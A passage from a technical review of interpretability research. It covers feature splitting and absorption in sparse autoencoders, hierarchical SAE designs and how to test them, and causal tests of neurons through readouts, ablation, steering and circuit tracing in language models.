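| B | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

E is a slightly unreliable dog neuron, whereas B misses one breed entirely. Only recall measured separately for each breed tells them apart. The rarer the missed breed, the less it lowers the average. If one dog in a hundred were a golden retriever, B's overlap would be 0.99, even though B would still miss every golden retriever.

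### Feature splitting

Holes like B's occur in real SAEs. They are related to a milder effect that Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for punctuation marks may split into separate features for full stops, commas and question marks.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split of this kind in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE had a feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem, since both features are easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful.

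Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more worried about splitting. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that if "punctuation mark" splits completely into narrower features, no feature stands for it any more, although the language model may still use the general concept. They cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

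To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train classifiers on the best feature for a concept, then the best two, and so on. They count the concept as split if adding one more feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. Under this test, D would pass as a single dog feature. B alone has an F1 of 0.95 for "dog", and adding A raises it to 1, so "dog" would count as split between A and B.

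### Feature absorption

A and B are an unusual split, however, because B looks like a feature for all dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead.

The paper's main example is a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that seems to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but another feature that responds to variants of that word does. The second feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

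Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution matters by removing the "short" feature and measuring the effect on the model's spelling. The effect was by far the largest of any feature. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the "short" feature for information about the word's first letter.

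Spelling is a convenient subject because every word has a known first letter, so researchers have a complete answer key. The prompt gives some words with their first letters and asks for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". The test then has five steps:

1. For each letter, train a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE features that best detect the letter, using the splitting test to decide how many to include.
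3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
4. For each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter depends on each active feature.
5. Count an absorption if one feature's effect exceeds every other feature's by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

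Because of step 2, whether a case counts as splitting or absorption depends on how common the child is. Golden retrievers are 10% of the dogs, so the splitting test counts A as one of the dog features, and no missed golden retrievers remain to count as absorption. If they were only 5%, adding A would raise F1 by about 0.026, which is too little for the test to include it, and the missed golden retrievers could count as absorption. If the detectors are otherwise perfect, the boundary is where the child makes up about 6% of the parent's cases.

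Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other language models. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The letter features in very sparse SAEs were precise but missed many words. In SAEs with many active features, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. No SAE's letter features did as well as the probes.

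The absorption rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed signal and cases where the parent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it outputs the answer. The rate covers only one kind of hierarchy, with letters as parents and words as children, and absorption could be more or less common in others, such as animals and breeds.

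### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A parent would stop firing on some of its own cases because of the penalty in the SAE's training objective. Let $p$ be the direction for "dog" and $c$ the direction for whatever sets golden retrievers apart from other dogs. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. A golden retriever produces the vector $p + c$, and any other dog produces $p$.

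One possible SAE has a feature for each direction, and both fire on a golden retriever. Another has features with directions $p$ and $p + c$, and only the second feature fires on a golden retriever. Both SAEs reconstruct every dog perfectly. As with the "red circle" unit, the penalty for a golden retriever is $2\lambda$ with two separate features and about $1.41\lambda$ with the combined one. Over the 100 dogs, the total penalty is $90\lambda + 10 \times 2\lambda = 110\lambda$ with separate features and about $104\lambda$ with absorption, so training favours the second SAE, in which the "dog" feature does not fire on golden retrievers.

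Training can reach this state gradually. Suppose the parent fires on golden retrievers at strength $1 - \delta$ and the child's direction is $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1:

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The penalty on a golden retriever is

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,\right]$$

This falls steadily from $2\lambda$ at $\delta = 0$ to $1.62\lambda$ at $\delta = 0.5$ and $1.41\lambda$ at $\delta = 1$, so every small step toward absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions, and in that case full absorption halves the penalty.

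Complete splitting happens when every child feature absorbs the parent. If each of the ten breeds had its own feature, the penalty per dog would be $2\lambda$ with a separate "dog" feature and $1.41\lambda$ with "dog" absorbed into the breed features. The lower penalty would favor absorption, and the "dog" feature would never fire.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation on synthetic data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned absorption for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty, because it leaves room for another feature to be active.

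Absorption was often partial. When the parent's strength varied across examples, the parent feature fired at 0.22 on an example where its true strength was 1. A test that counts any activation above zero as firing would not detect this, so tests of hierarchy should also compare strengths.

### Features made of other features

A child feature that has absorbed its parent has a direction with two parts, and researchers can separate them. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work on "meta-SAEs", in which researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

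A feature can therefore respond to exactly one thing and still not be a basic unit. The "Einstein" feature might score perfectly on coherence and specificity, because those scores depend on when it fires. The decomposition depends on its direction, which shows what it contributes to the reconstruction. Likewise, if A has absorbed "dog", its direction contains "dog", but the golden retriever examples that activate A would not reveal this.

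Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, use nearly the same method to build a hierarchy. They train both SAEs together on models that process images and text, and treat the units of the second SAE as broader concepts. For example, "barrel" and "drum" might both belong to "cylinder". They report more coherent groups of concepts than earlier SAEs produced, and they can steer the model's output with a whole group at once.

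However, the parts of a direction may not be broader concepts of the same kind. "Physicist" is a plausible parent for "Einstein", but "starts with E" is only a property of the word. The second SAE also takes directions as input rather than images, so researchers would have to define when one of its units is active on an image before they could test whether a parent fires whenever its child does. If they counted a unit as active whenever one of its children was, it would pass this test by definition.

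### Nested dictionaries

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues order the features and require several nested groups to reconstruct the input without help from later features. If the groups contain the first $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ features, the reconstruction error becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m_i)} \rVert^2$$

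where $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone.

The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose "dog" is in the first group and "golden retriever" is in a later one. If "dog" fires on a golden retriever, the first group's reconstruction lacks only $c$, and its squared error is 1. If "dog" doesn't fire, the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and removes $0.59\lambda$ from the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. If the parent and child are in the same group, this protection is lost and the objective favors absorption as much as before.

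Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE, the standard design it is based on. The Matryoshka SAE had 65,536 features in five nested groups. Both SAEs averaged 40 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

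The drop in absorption is very large relative to the two-point loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. Description scores, with GPT-4o mini as judge, were about the same as for BatchTopK. Such scores would probably not reflect the difference in absorption, since "dogs" is an almost perfect description of B.

Bussmann and colleagues also looked at meaning rather than spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had features of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a general feature that still fired on both names, as well as narrower features for them. This is the same test as recall by breed, but for a single chosen example. They leave studies of how people understand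 the features to future work.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity. Zhao and colleagues argue that a mistake in an early feature does repeated damage because every larger group has to reuse that feature. Their analysis uses a simplified linear model, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

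### Children that fire only with their parents

A Matryoshka SAE has broad and narrow features but doesn't specify which narrow features belong to which broad ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds these links into the design. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-features. This small SAE is used only when the top-level feature is active, and at most one of its sub-features can then contribute. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what makes a corgi different from other dogs.

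Containment, the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires, is therefore always 100%. The design guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the parent covers the child's concept. Suppose that the parent, B, fires on just one of the ten golden retrievers, and that the child, A, can fire only when B does. A will then fire on that one dog and miss the other nine, so containment is 100% even though B misses most of the golden retrievers.

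Muchane and colleagues measured coverage separately with a version of the first-letter test and found less absorption than in standard TopK SAEs. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. If features stand for meanings, translations should share many of them. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 features, compared with 3.1 for a standard SAE, and the new design produced more shared features for all six pairs of languages. This suggests less duplication at the top level, but it is weak evidence of whether the sub-features are in the right place.

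The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. A feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage in the narrow sense, and one for airports has sub-features for American airports and for airport size. The examples are persuasive, but divorce and airport size are topics within a broader topic, not kinds of marriage or airport. That relation is looser than the one between "golden retriever" and "dog". One of the marriage examples is a proposed tie-up between Oracle and another firm, and someone would have to decide whether it belongs there.

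### Learned links between levels

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes HSAE, a set of four SAEs in which the links between features are learned during training. The SAEs have 2,048 to 16,384 features, each twice the size of the one before. Periodically, each feature gets a new parent, the most similar feature in the next smaller SAE, except for the 20% of features with the weakest matches, which have no parent. An extra term in the objective pushes each parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's.

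The parent can stay inactive here when the child fires, so measuring containment tests the hierarchy. Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs separately, then linked their features in the same way.

| Model and layer | Parent fires when child does: HSAE | Separate SAEs | Child fires when parent does: HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
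| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Parents fire with their children far more often than chance predicts. With 50 of 2,048 features active at a time, an average parent in the smallest SAE would fire on only 2.4% of a child's firings by chance. HSAE also does better than the comparison in every case. But the parent still fails to fire on a fifth to a quarter of its children's firings on Gemma, and on about two thirds on Qwen3. These figures are averages over pairs, so many links could be perfect while some are useless.

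High scores in both directions are not clearly a good sign either. If the "child" of D were an exact copy of D, the two would always fire together, and both scores would be 1. For D and A, a correct pair, the second score is only 0.1. Near-copies are a realistic possibility in HSAE, because each SAE is only twice as large as the one before and parents average about 1.6 children.

When a larger SAE copies a feature from a smaller one, the copy can hide a gap in a broader feature. Suppose the smaller SAE has feature A for golden retrievers and feature B for all other dogs. In the larger SAE, the golden retriever feature would most naturally link to A, and the features for other breeds would link to B. Every link would have perfect containment, although no parent covers all dogs. Finding the gap would require labels.

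Luo and colleagues ran the first-letter test in a version from SAEBench that scores absorption as a fraction. Their results are not directly comparable with those for Matryoshka SAEs.

| Features in the SAE | Absorption: separate SAEs | Absorption: HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 8,192 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| 16,384 | 0.156 | 0.078 |

Absorption increases with dictionary size in both designs, but HSAE roughly halves it at the two larger sizes. HSAE also reconstructs almost as well, explaining 71.0% of the variance at the largest size, compared with 71.2% for the other design.

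To check meaning, they gave 5,000 pairs of linked features to the language model Qwen3-Max. For each feature, it saw 15 texts, including the ten that activated the feature most strongly, and judged whether one feature's concept was a more specific version of the other's. It approved pairs more often for HSAE than for separate SAEs. But the question did not specify which feature was the parent, so a pair in the wrong order could pass. Since the texts show only where each feature fires, a parent that doesn't fire where its child does could also pass. If B's texts all showed dogs and A's all showed golden retrievers, a judge would reasonably approve the pair, even if B did not fire on golden retrievers.

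### When containment is misleading

Containment can also be high for unrelated features. Cao and colleagues found a feature about politics wrongly identified as the child of one about times and days. They trace the error to weak activations. The parent fired faintly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and the test counted any activation above zero. Containment can also be misleading when the parent fires very often. One feature with no evident meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and most of the narrower features they could interpret had perfect containment in it.

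They therefore add a condition on directions. Let $d^*$ be the true direction of the child's concept, which they estimate by training a probe to recognise the child's firings. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the directions of the parent and child features, the score is

$$\min\left(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

The score is high only if both features point partly toward the child's concept. The politics feature does not meet this condition because the direction for times and days contributes little to that feature.

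This condition is not enough without containment. For a feature about Mondays, a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe more closely than the general feature for times and days did, so a search by direction alone would have chosen the prefix feature. The condition also fails to detect absorption. With the directions used earlier, a golden retriever's true direction is $p + c$, and its cosine with the "dog" direction $p$ is 0.71 whether or not the "dog" feature fires on golden retrievers. Containment detects this error, so the two conditions work best together.

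Cao and colleagues build both into the Tree SAE, in which a child can fire only if its parent does. To compare designs, they sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a pair as hierarchical if both of its directions were among the five closest to the child's probe, out of about 24,000 in the dictionary. Tree SAEs had the highest share of pairs that passed, and their absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka SAEs.

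Some of this success is built in, because the Tree SAE's objective pushes parents toward the condition that the test measures. But the Tree SAE also did best when the researchers ignored its tree and searched for pairs by containment, as they did for the other designs. Features under the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of one another. Some pairs in the tree still failed the test, and the rigid structure left more features that never fire.

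The same experiments suggest that good results on synthetic tests of hierarchy may not carry over to language models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents Matching Pursuit SAEs as a way to extract hierarchical features and tests them on synthetic data, where, according to Cao and colleagues, they recover the structure better than Matryoshka SAEs. On GPT-2 Small, however, they had more absorption and more splitting than plain TopK SAEs.

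### Parents and children among neurons

Hierarchies can also appear in the network's own neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) record the activations of a layer's neurons on many tokens in a table, then approximate it as the product of two smaller tables. One lists the neurons in each group and their weights, and the other gives the non-negative strength of each group on each token. Each group is a candidate feature and, unlike an SAE feature, consists of a few specific neurons.

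Applying the method again to the groups themselves merged narrow concepts into broader ones, the reverse of feature splitting. For example, the groups for Python and JavaScript combined into one for programming. A method that has to describe many groups with fewer will always merge some of them, so the result is informative only because the merged groups make sense.

For weekdays, they found that the groups for different days share a core set of neurons, and that each day also has its own neurons that promote or suppress it in the model's output. This suggests a causal version of the coverage test. Strengthening the shared neurons should make every weekday more likely, including the rare ones, while strengthening Monday's own neurons should favour Monday over the other days. A parent that misses one of the days would fail, because strengthening it would leave that day unaffected. The test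 also avoids the problem of weak activations, because it depends on the neurons' effects rather than on a chosen threshold for firing.

### What a test of hierarchy needs

A parent and child can go wrong in several independent ways, so no single number is enough. A full test would check five properties:

- **Coherence.** The inputs that activate each unit belong together at that unit's level.
- **Parent recall.** The parent fires on the cases of every child concept. The lowest recall matters more than the average.
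- **Child specificity.** The child fires on its own concept and not on related ones.
- **Containment.** The parent fires whenever the child does, and not just faintly.
- **Recognisable order.** People agree that the child's concept is a narrower version of the parent's.

The invented neurons show how a pair can do well on some of these and badly on others. In the table, the child concept is "cat" for the pair that includes a cat neuron and "golden retriever" for the other pairs.

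| Parent | Child | Parent recall on child concept | Containment | Child precision | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | Hole in the parent |
| B, if it fires on one golden retriever | A, if it needs B to fire | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Both miss nine dogs |
| D | A copy of D | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Child is no narrower |
| All cats and all cars | All cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | Parent mixes two concepts |

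The neuron for cats and cars has a perfect score on all three measures, so coherence needs its own test. A neuron for "dogs on lawns" would pose a similar problem for the order of levels, because it would fit perfectly under D, but people might not see "dogs on lawns" as a kind of dog.

Published tests cover these properties unevenly.

| Study | Coherence | Parent recall | Child specificity | Containment | Recognisable order |
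|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Not tested | First letters | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Description scores | First letters | Not tested | Synthetic data | Examples |
| Muchane and colleagues | Examples | First letters | One sub-feature at a time, by design | Guaranteed by design | Examples |
| Luo and colleagues | Description scores | First letters | Overlap between siblings | Measured | Language model as judge |
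| Cao and colleagues | Description scores | First letters | Overlap between siblings | Guaranteed by design | Directions and examples |

Parent recall has been measured almost entirely on spelling, where labels need no human annotation. Measuring it for meaning would require a dataset with labels at two levels, such as photographs of dogs sorted by breed. Researchers could then report a unit's lowest recall on any breed next to its overall score for "dog". This requires only labels and activations, so it would work equally well for neurons and extracted features.

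The order of levels is the least tested property, since the evidence so far comes from a language model's judgement and from examples that researchers picked. People could judge it fairly easily by looking at inputs for two linked units, without knowing which is the supposed parent, and saying which concept is broader and whether it includes the other. An intruder test with closely related intruders, such as a poodle among golden retrievers, would also test how specific the child unit is.

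## What a unit does in the network: causal tests

Nearly all the measures described so far judge a unit by the inputs that activate it. But a unit also changes what the network does next, and the same change may be useful for inputs that seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, give an example from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. One of its neurons fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by those inputs, it is as mixed as neuron C, which activates for cats and cars. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

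### What a neuron adds

A language model represents each token as a vector $x$, and each layer updates this vector by adding to it. A neuron computes its activation $a$ from $x$, multiplies a fixed vector of its own, $w$, by that activation, and adds the result. In many recent models, including Llama 3.1, the activation is a product of two parts:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

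The first part acts as a gate. SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, so the neuron does little unless $g \cdot x$ is well above zero. The second part sets the sign. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = 2$, the activation is about 5.7. If $u \cdot x = -2$ instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and the poles can have quite different effects. When the John neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds a multiple of $-w$, the direction that favours "John".

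A neuron's inputs therefore determine how much of its vector it adds, but not which vector. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

### Readouts, ablation and steering

Researchers can use a model's weights and gradients to estimate which words a vector makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap use a readout called the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens is based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when a number at an earlier layer changes slightly. This table varies with the text, so the J-lens averages it over many token positions. If $J$ is the average for a layer, a neuron in that layer changes the scores of the possible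 next tokens by roughly $a\,Jw$.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version works largely by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that weights can also mislead about a unit's role, because a large weight can join two units that never interact on real data.

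Features with similar descriptions can also differ in their causal effects. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on the prompt tested. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they could be about blue, but only one had an effect. The researchers chose the groups because they had this property, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

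A readout or description is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening. In ablation, they replace the unit's activation with a neutral value and see what changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the network in a state that doesn't normally occur. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6. Later layers were trained on values around 5, so setting it to zero may disrupt them even if the neuron carries no useful information. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, here about 5, and so removes only the variation. For D, whose average over the 1,000 images is 0.1, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters.

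If the John neuron does what its readout suggests, ablating it should make "John" less likely after both prompts. Finding no effect would prove less than finding one, because other neurons may make the same contribution. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In steering, researchers strengthen, weaken or reverse a unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. An automated description linked one neuron to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Scaling that neuron's activation to between zero and twice its usual value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state,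 for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the questions. Steering shows that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital, although the description makes it sound like a minor detector of phrasing.

Very strong steering is harder to interpret. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment that pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the language model Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In about 4% of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as the typical vector they were added to, far more than one neuron would normally contribute. About a third of the replies under strong pushes also changed when the only difference was the other prompts processed at the same time. The smallpox reply therefore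 doesn't establish that the neuron normally has anything to do with smallpox.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used readouts and interventions to measure how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, and a case counts as mixed only if both concepts are in the same contribution. Firing on varied inputs doesn't count as mixing, so the John neuron passes. Adding different concepts at the two poles apparently doesn't count either, so a neuron that added "Monday" when positive and "volcano" when negative could pass in every case.

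They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This matters for the count because, if the meaning changed with every layer, it would be unclear which concept a neuron adds.

The count still depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated, and a readout in words can hide a difference between things with the same name. Here, "John" refers to a program in one prompt and a person in the other. That difference would matter if later layers had to work out when John lived, but not if the neuron's function is to help the model write the name.

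A unit can respond to several concepts but promote only one in the output, or respond to one and promote several. Suppose C, which fires on cats and cars, belongs to a captioning model. Its output vector might favour just one word, "jaguar". Another neuron might fire only on the word "bark" but favour both "dog" and "tree", so that the rest of the sentence determines which is right.

| Neuron | Fires on | Favours | By inputs | By output |
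|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Dogs | "dog" | Single | Single |
| C, in one model | Cats and cars | "jaguar" | Mixed | Single |
| "Bark" neuron | The word "bark" | "dog" and "tree" | Single | Mixed |
| C, in another model | Cats and cars | "fur" and "wheel" | Mixed | Mixed |

Calling a neuron monosemantic is therefore ambiguous unless the claim specifies whether it is about the neuron's inputs or its output. C would not count as monosemantic in either model under the intruder test or the similarity scores. Under Shone and Dunlap's count, it would fail only in the second model. The "bark" neuron would also fail that count, though it would pass any test based on inputs. Bricken and colleagues' rubric added points for both inputs and output, so a middling total could reflect a mixture in either one without showing which.

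This distinction explains some apparent disagreements. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons highly salient for one concept consistently respond to others. This finding is about inputs, so it doesn't contradict the 1% figure. The paper also found that different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap, as with the version of C that fires at 10 on cats and 4 on cars. It suggests intervening only within one concept's range, for example by ablating C only when its activation is between 3 and 5, which would leave its response to cats intact. But C would still add the same vector for cats and cars, with a smaller magnitude for cars.

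A neuron's effect on the network may match a single concept more closely than the text that makes it fire does. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which depends on when they fire, and to steer models, which depends on what they add. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the neurons were compared with different methods in each task.

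### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers have usually built circuits from extracted features because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large and too hard to read. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation on subject–verb agreement, such as whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is".

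Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as the difference between the two verbs' scores. Arora and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on $m$, keep the top few as the circuit and set every other unit to its mean. If $m(M)$ is the preference of the whole model, $m(C)$ the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every unit ablated, then

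$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the margin in favor of "are" is 4 in the whole model, 3.8 in the circuit alone and 0 in the fully ablated model, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. The same ratio should then be close to 0. A high ratio would mean that the rest of the network could do the task without the circuit.

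About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Two changes from earlier work explain the small size. First, earlier comparisons had treated the numbers in a layer's output as neurons, although each number sums contributions from many neurons. Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. Second, a better method of estimating each unit's effect, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, removed the remaining difference in size between neuron and SAE circuits. The final ablations used the original network, so the approximations could not inflate the results.

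This gives more reason to doubt the baselines in the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues and in the BERT study, which also treated the numbers in a layer's hidden state as neurons.

A small and faithful circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. If C helped a model recognise cats, it would belong in the circuit for a task about cats, but that task would not test its response to cars. The agreement test uses four sentence patterns, with 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each, so it shows only what the neurons do in those sentences.

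For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that researchers at Anthropic had found with extracted features in a different model. This match is hard to explain as a coincidence, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they were easy to describe, so we can't infer much about the other 234 from them.

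### The Goodfire study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case for ordinary neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most weak activations therefore matter little to the model's predictions. But this kind of sparsity does not directly indicate how many concepts a neuron stands for. For example, C and D are equally sparse because each fires on 100 of the 1,000 images.

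Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron in different contexts and how later neurons use its output. They grouped circuits with similar functions into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. One neuron, for instance, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

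Grouping by function could identify C as mixed even if both its concepts activated it equally. C has two modes if "fur" neurons drive it on cats and "cat" neurons use its output, while "wheel" neurons drive it on cars and "vehicle" neurons use its output. The John neuron is harder to classify because different earlier neurons presumably drive it in the two prompts, but its effect is the same. Whether it has one mode or two would depend on how much weight the grouping gives to causes versus effects.

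Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of the researchers' several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used a neuron's description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random, which barely penalises a description that is too broad, such as "dogs" for neuron A.

A more demanding test measures whether the description captures the activations that affect the model's output. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible replacement would lower it to 2.02. The repairable damage is 0.08, and repairing 73% of it would lower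 the loss to about 2.04. Unlike the correlation used in earlier simulation tests, this measure gives most weight to errors that affect the model's output. However, "cats and cars" would still pass as a description of C, as it would under other description scores.

The 73% figure applies where neurons fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd, and that stronger firings are easier to describe. These extremes are a reasonable place to look for a neuron's main role, but looking only there can miss a second one. For example, the uneven version of C has only cats above its 97th percentile.

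### The audit of neuron poles

A month before the Goodfire study, its co-author Cammarata published the most widely discussed figure, from preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

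Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If every neuron used both poles, and each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job regardless of the other, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole ($0.9^2 = 0.81$). Even those neurons could have two different jobs, one for each sign. Treating the poles separately is still defensible, since they add opposite vectors and the network can use them for different purposes.

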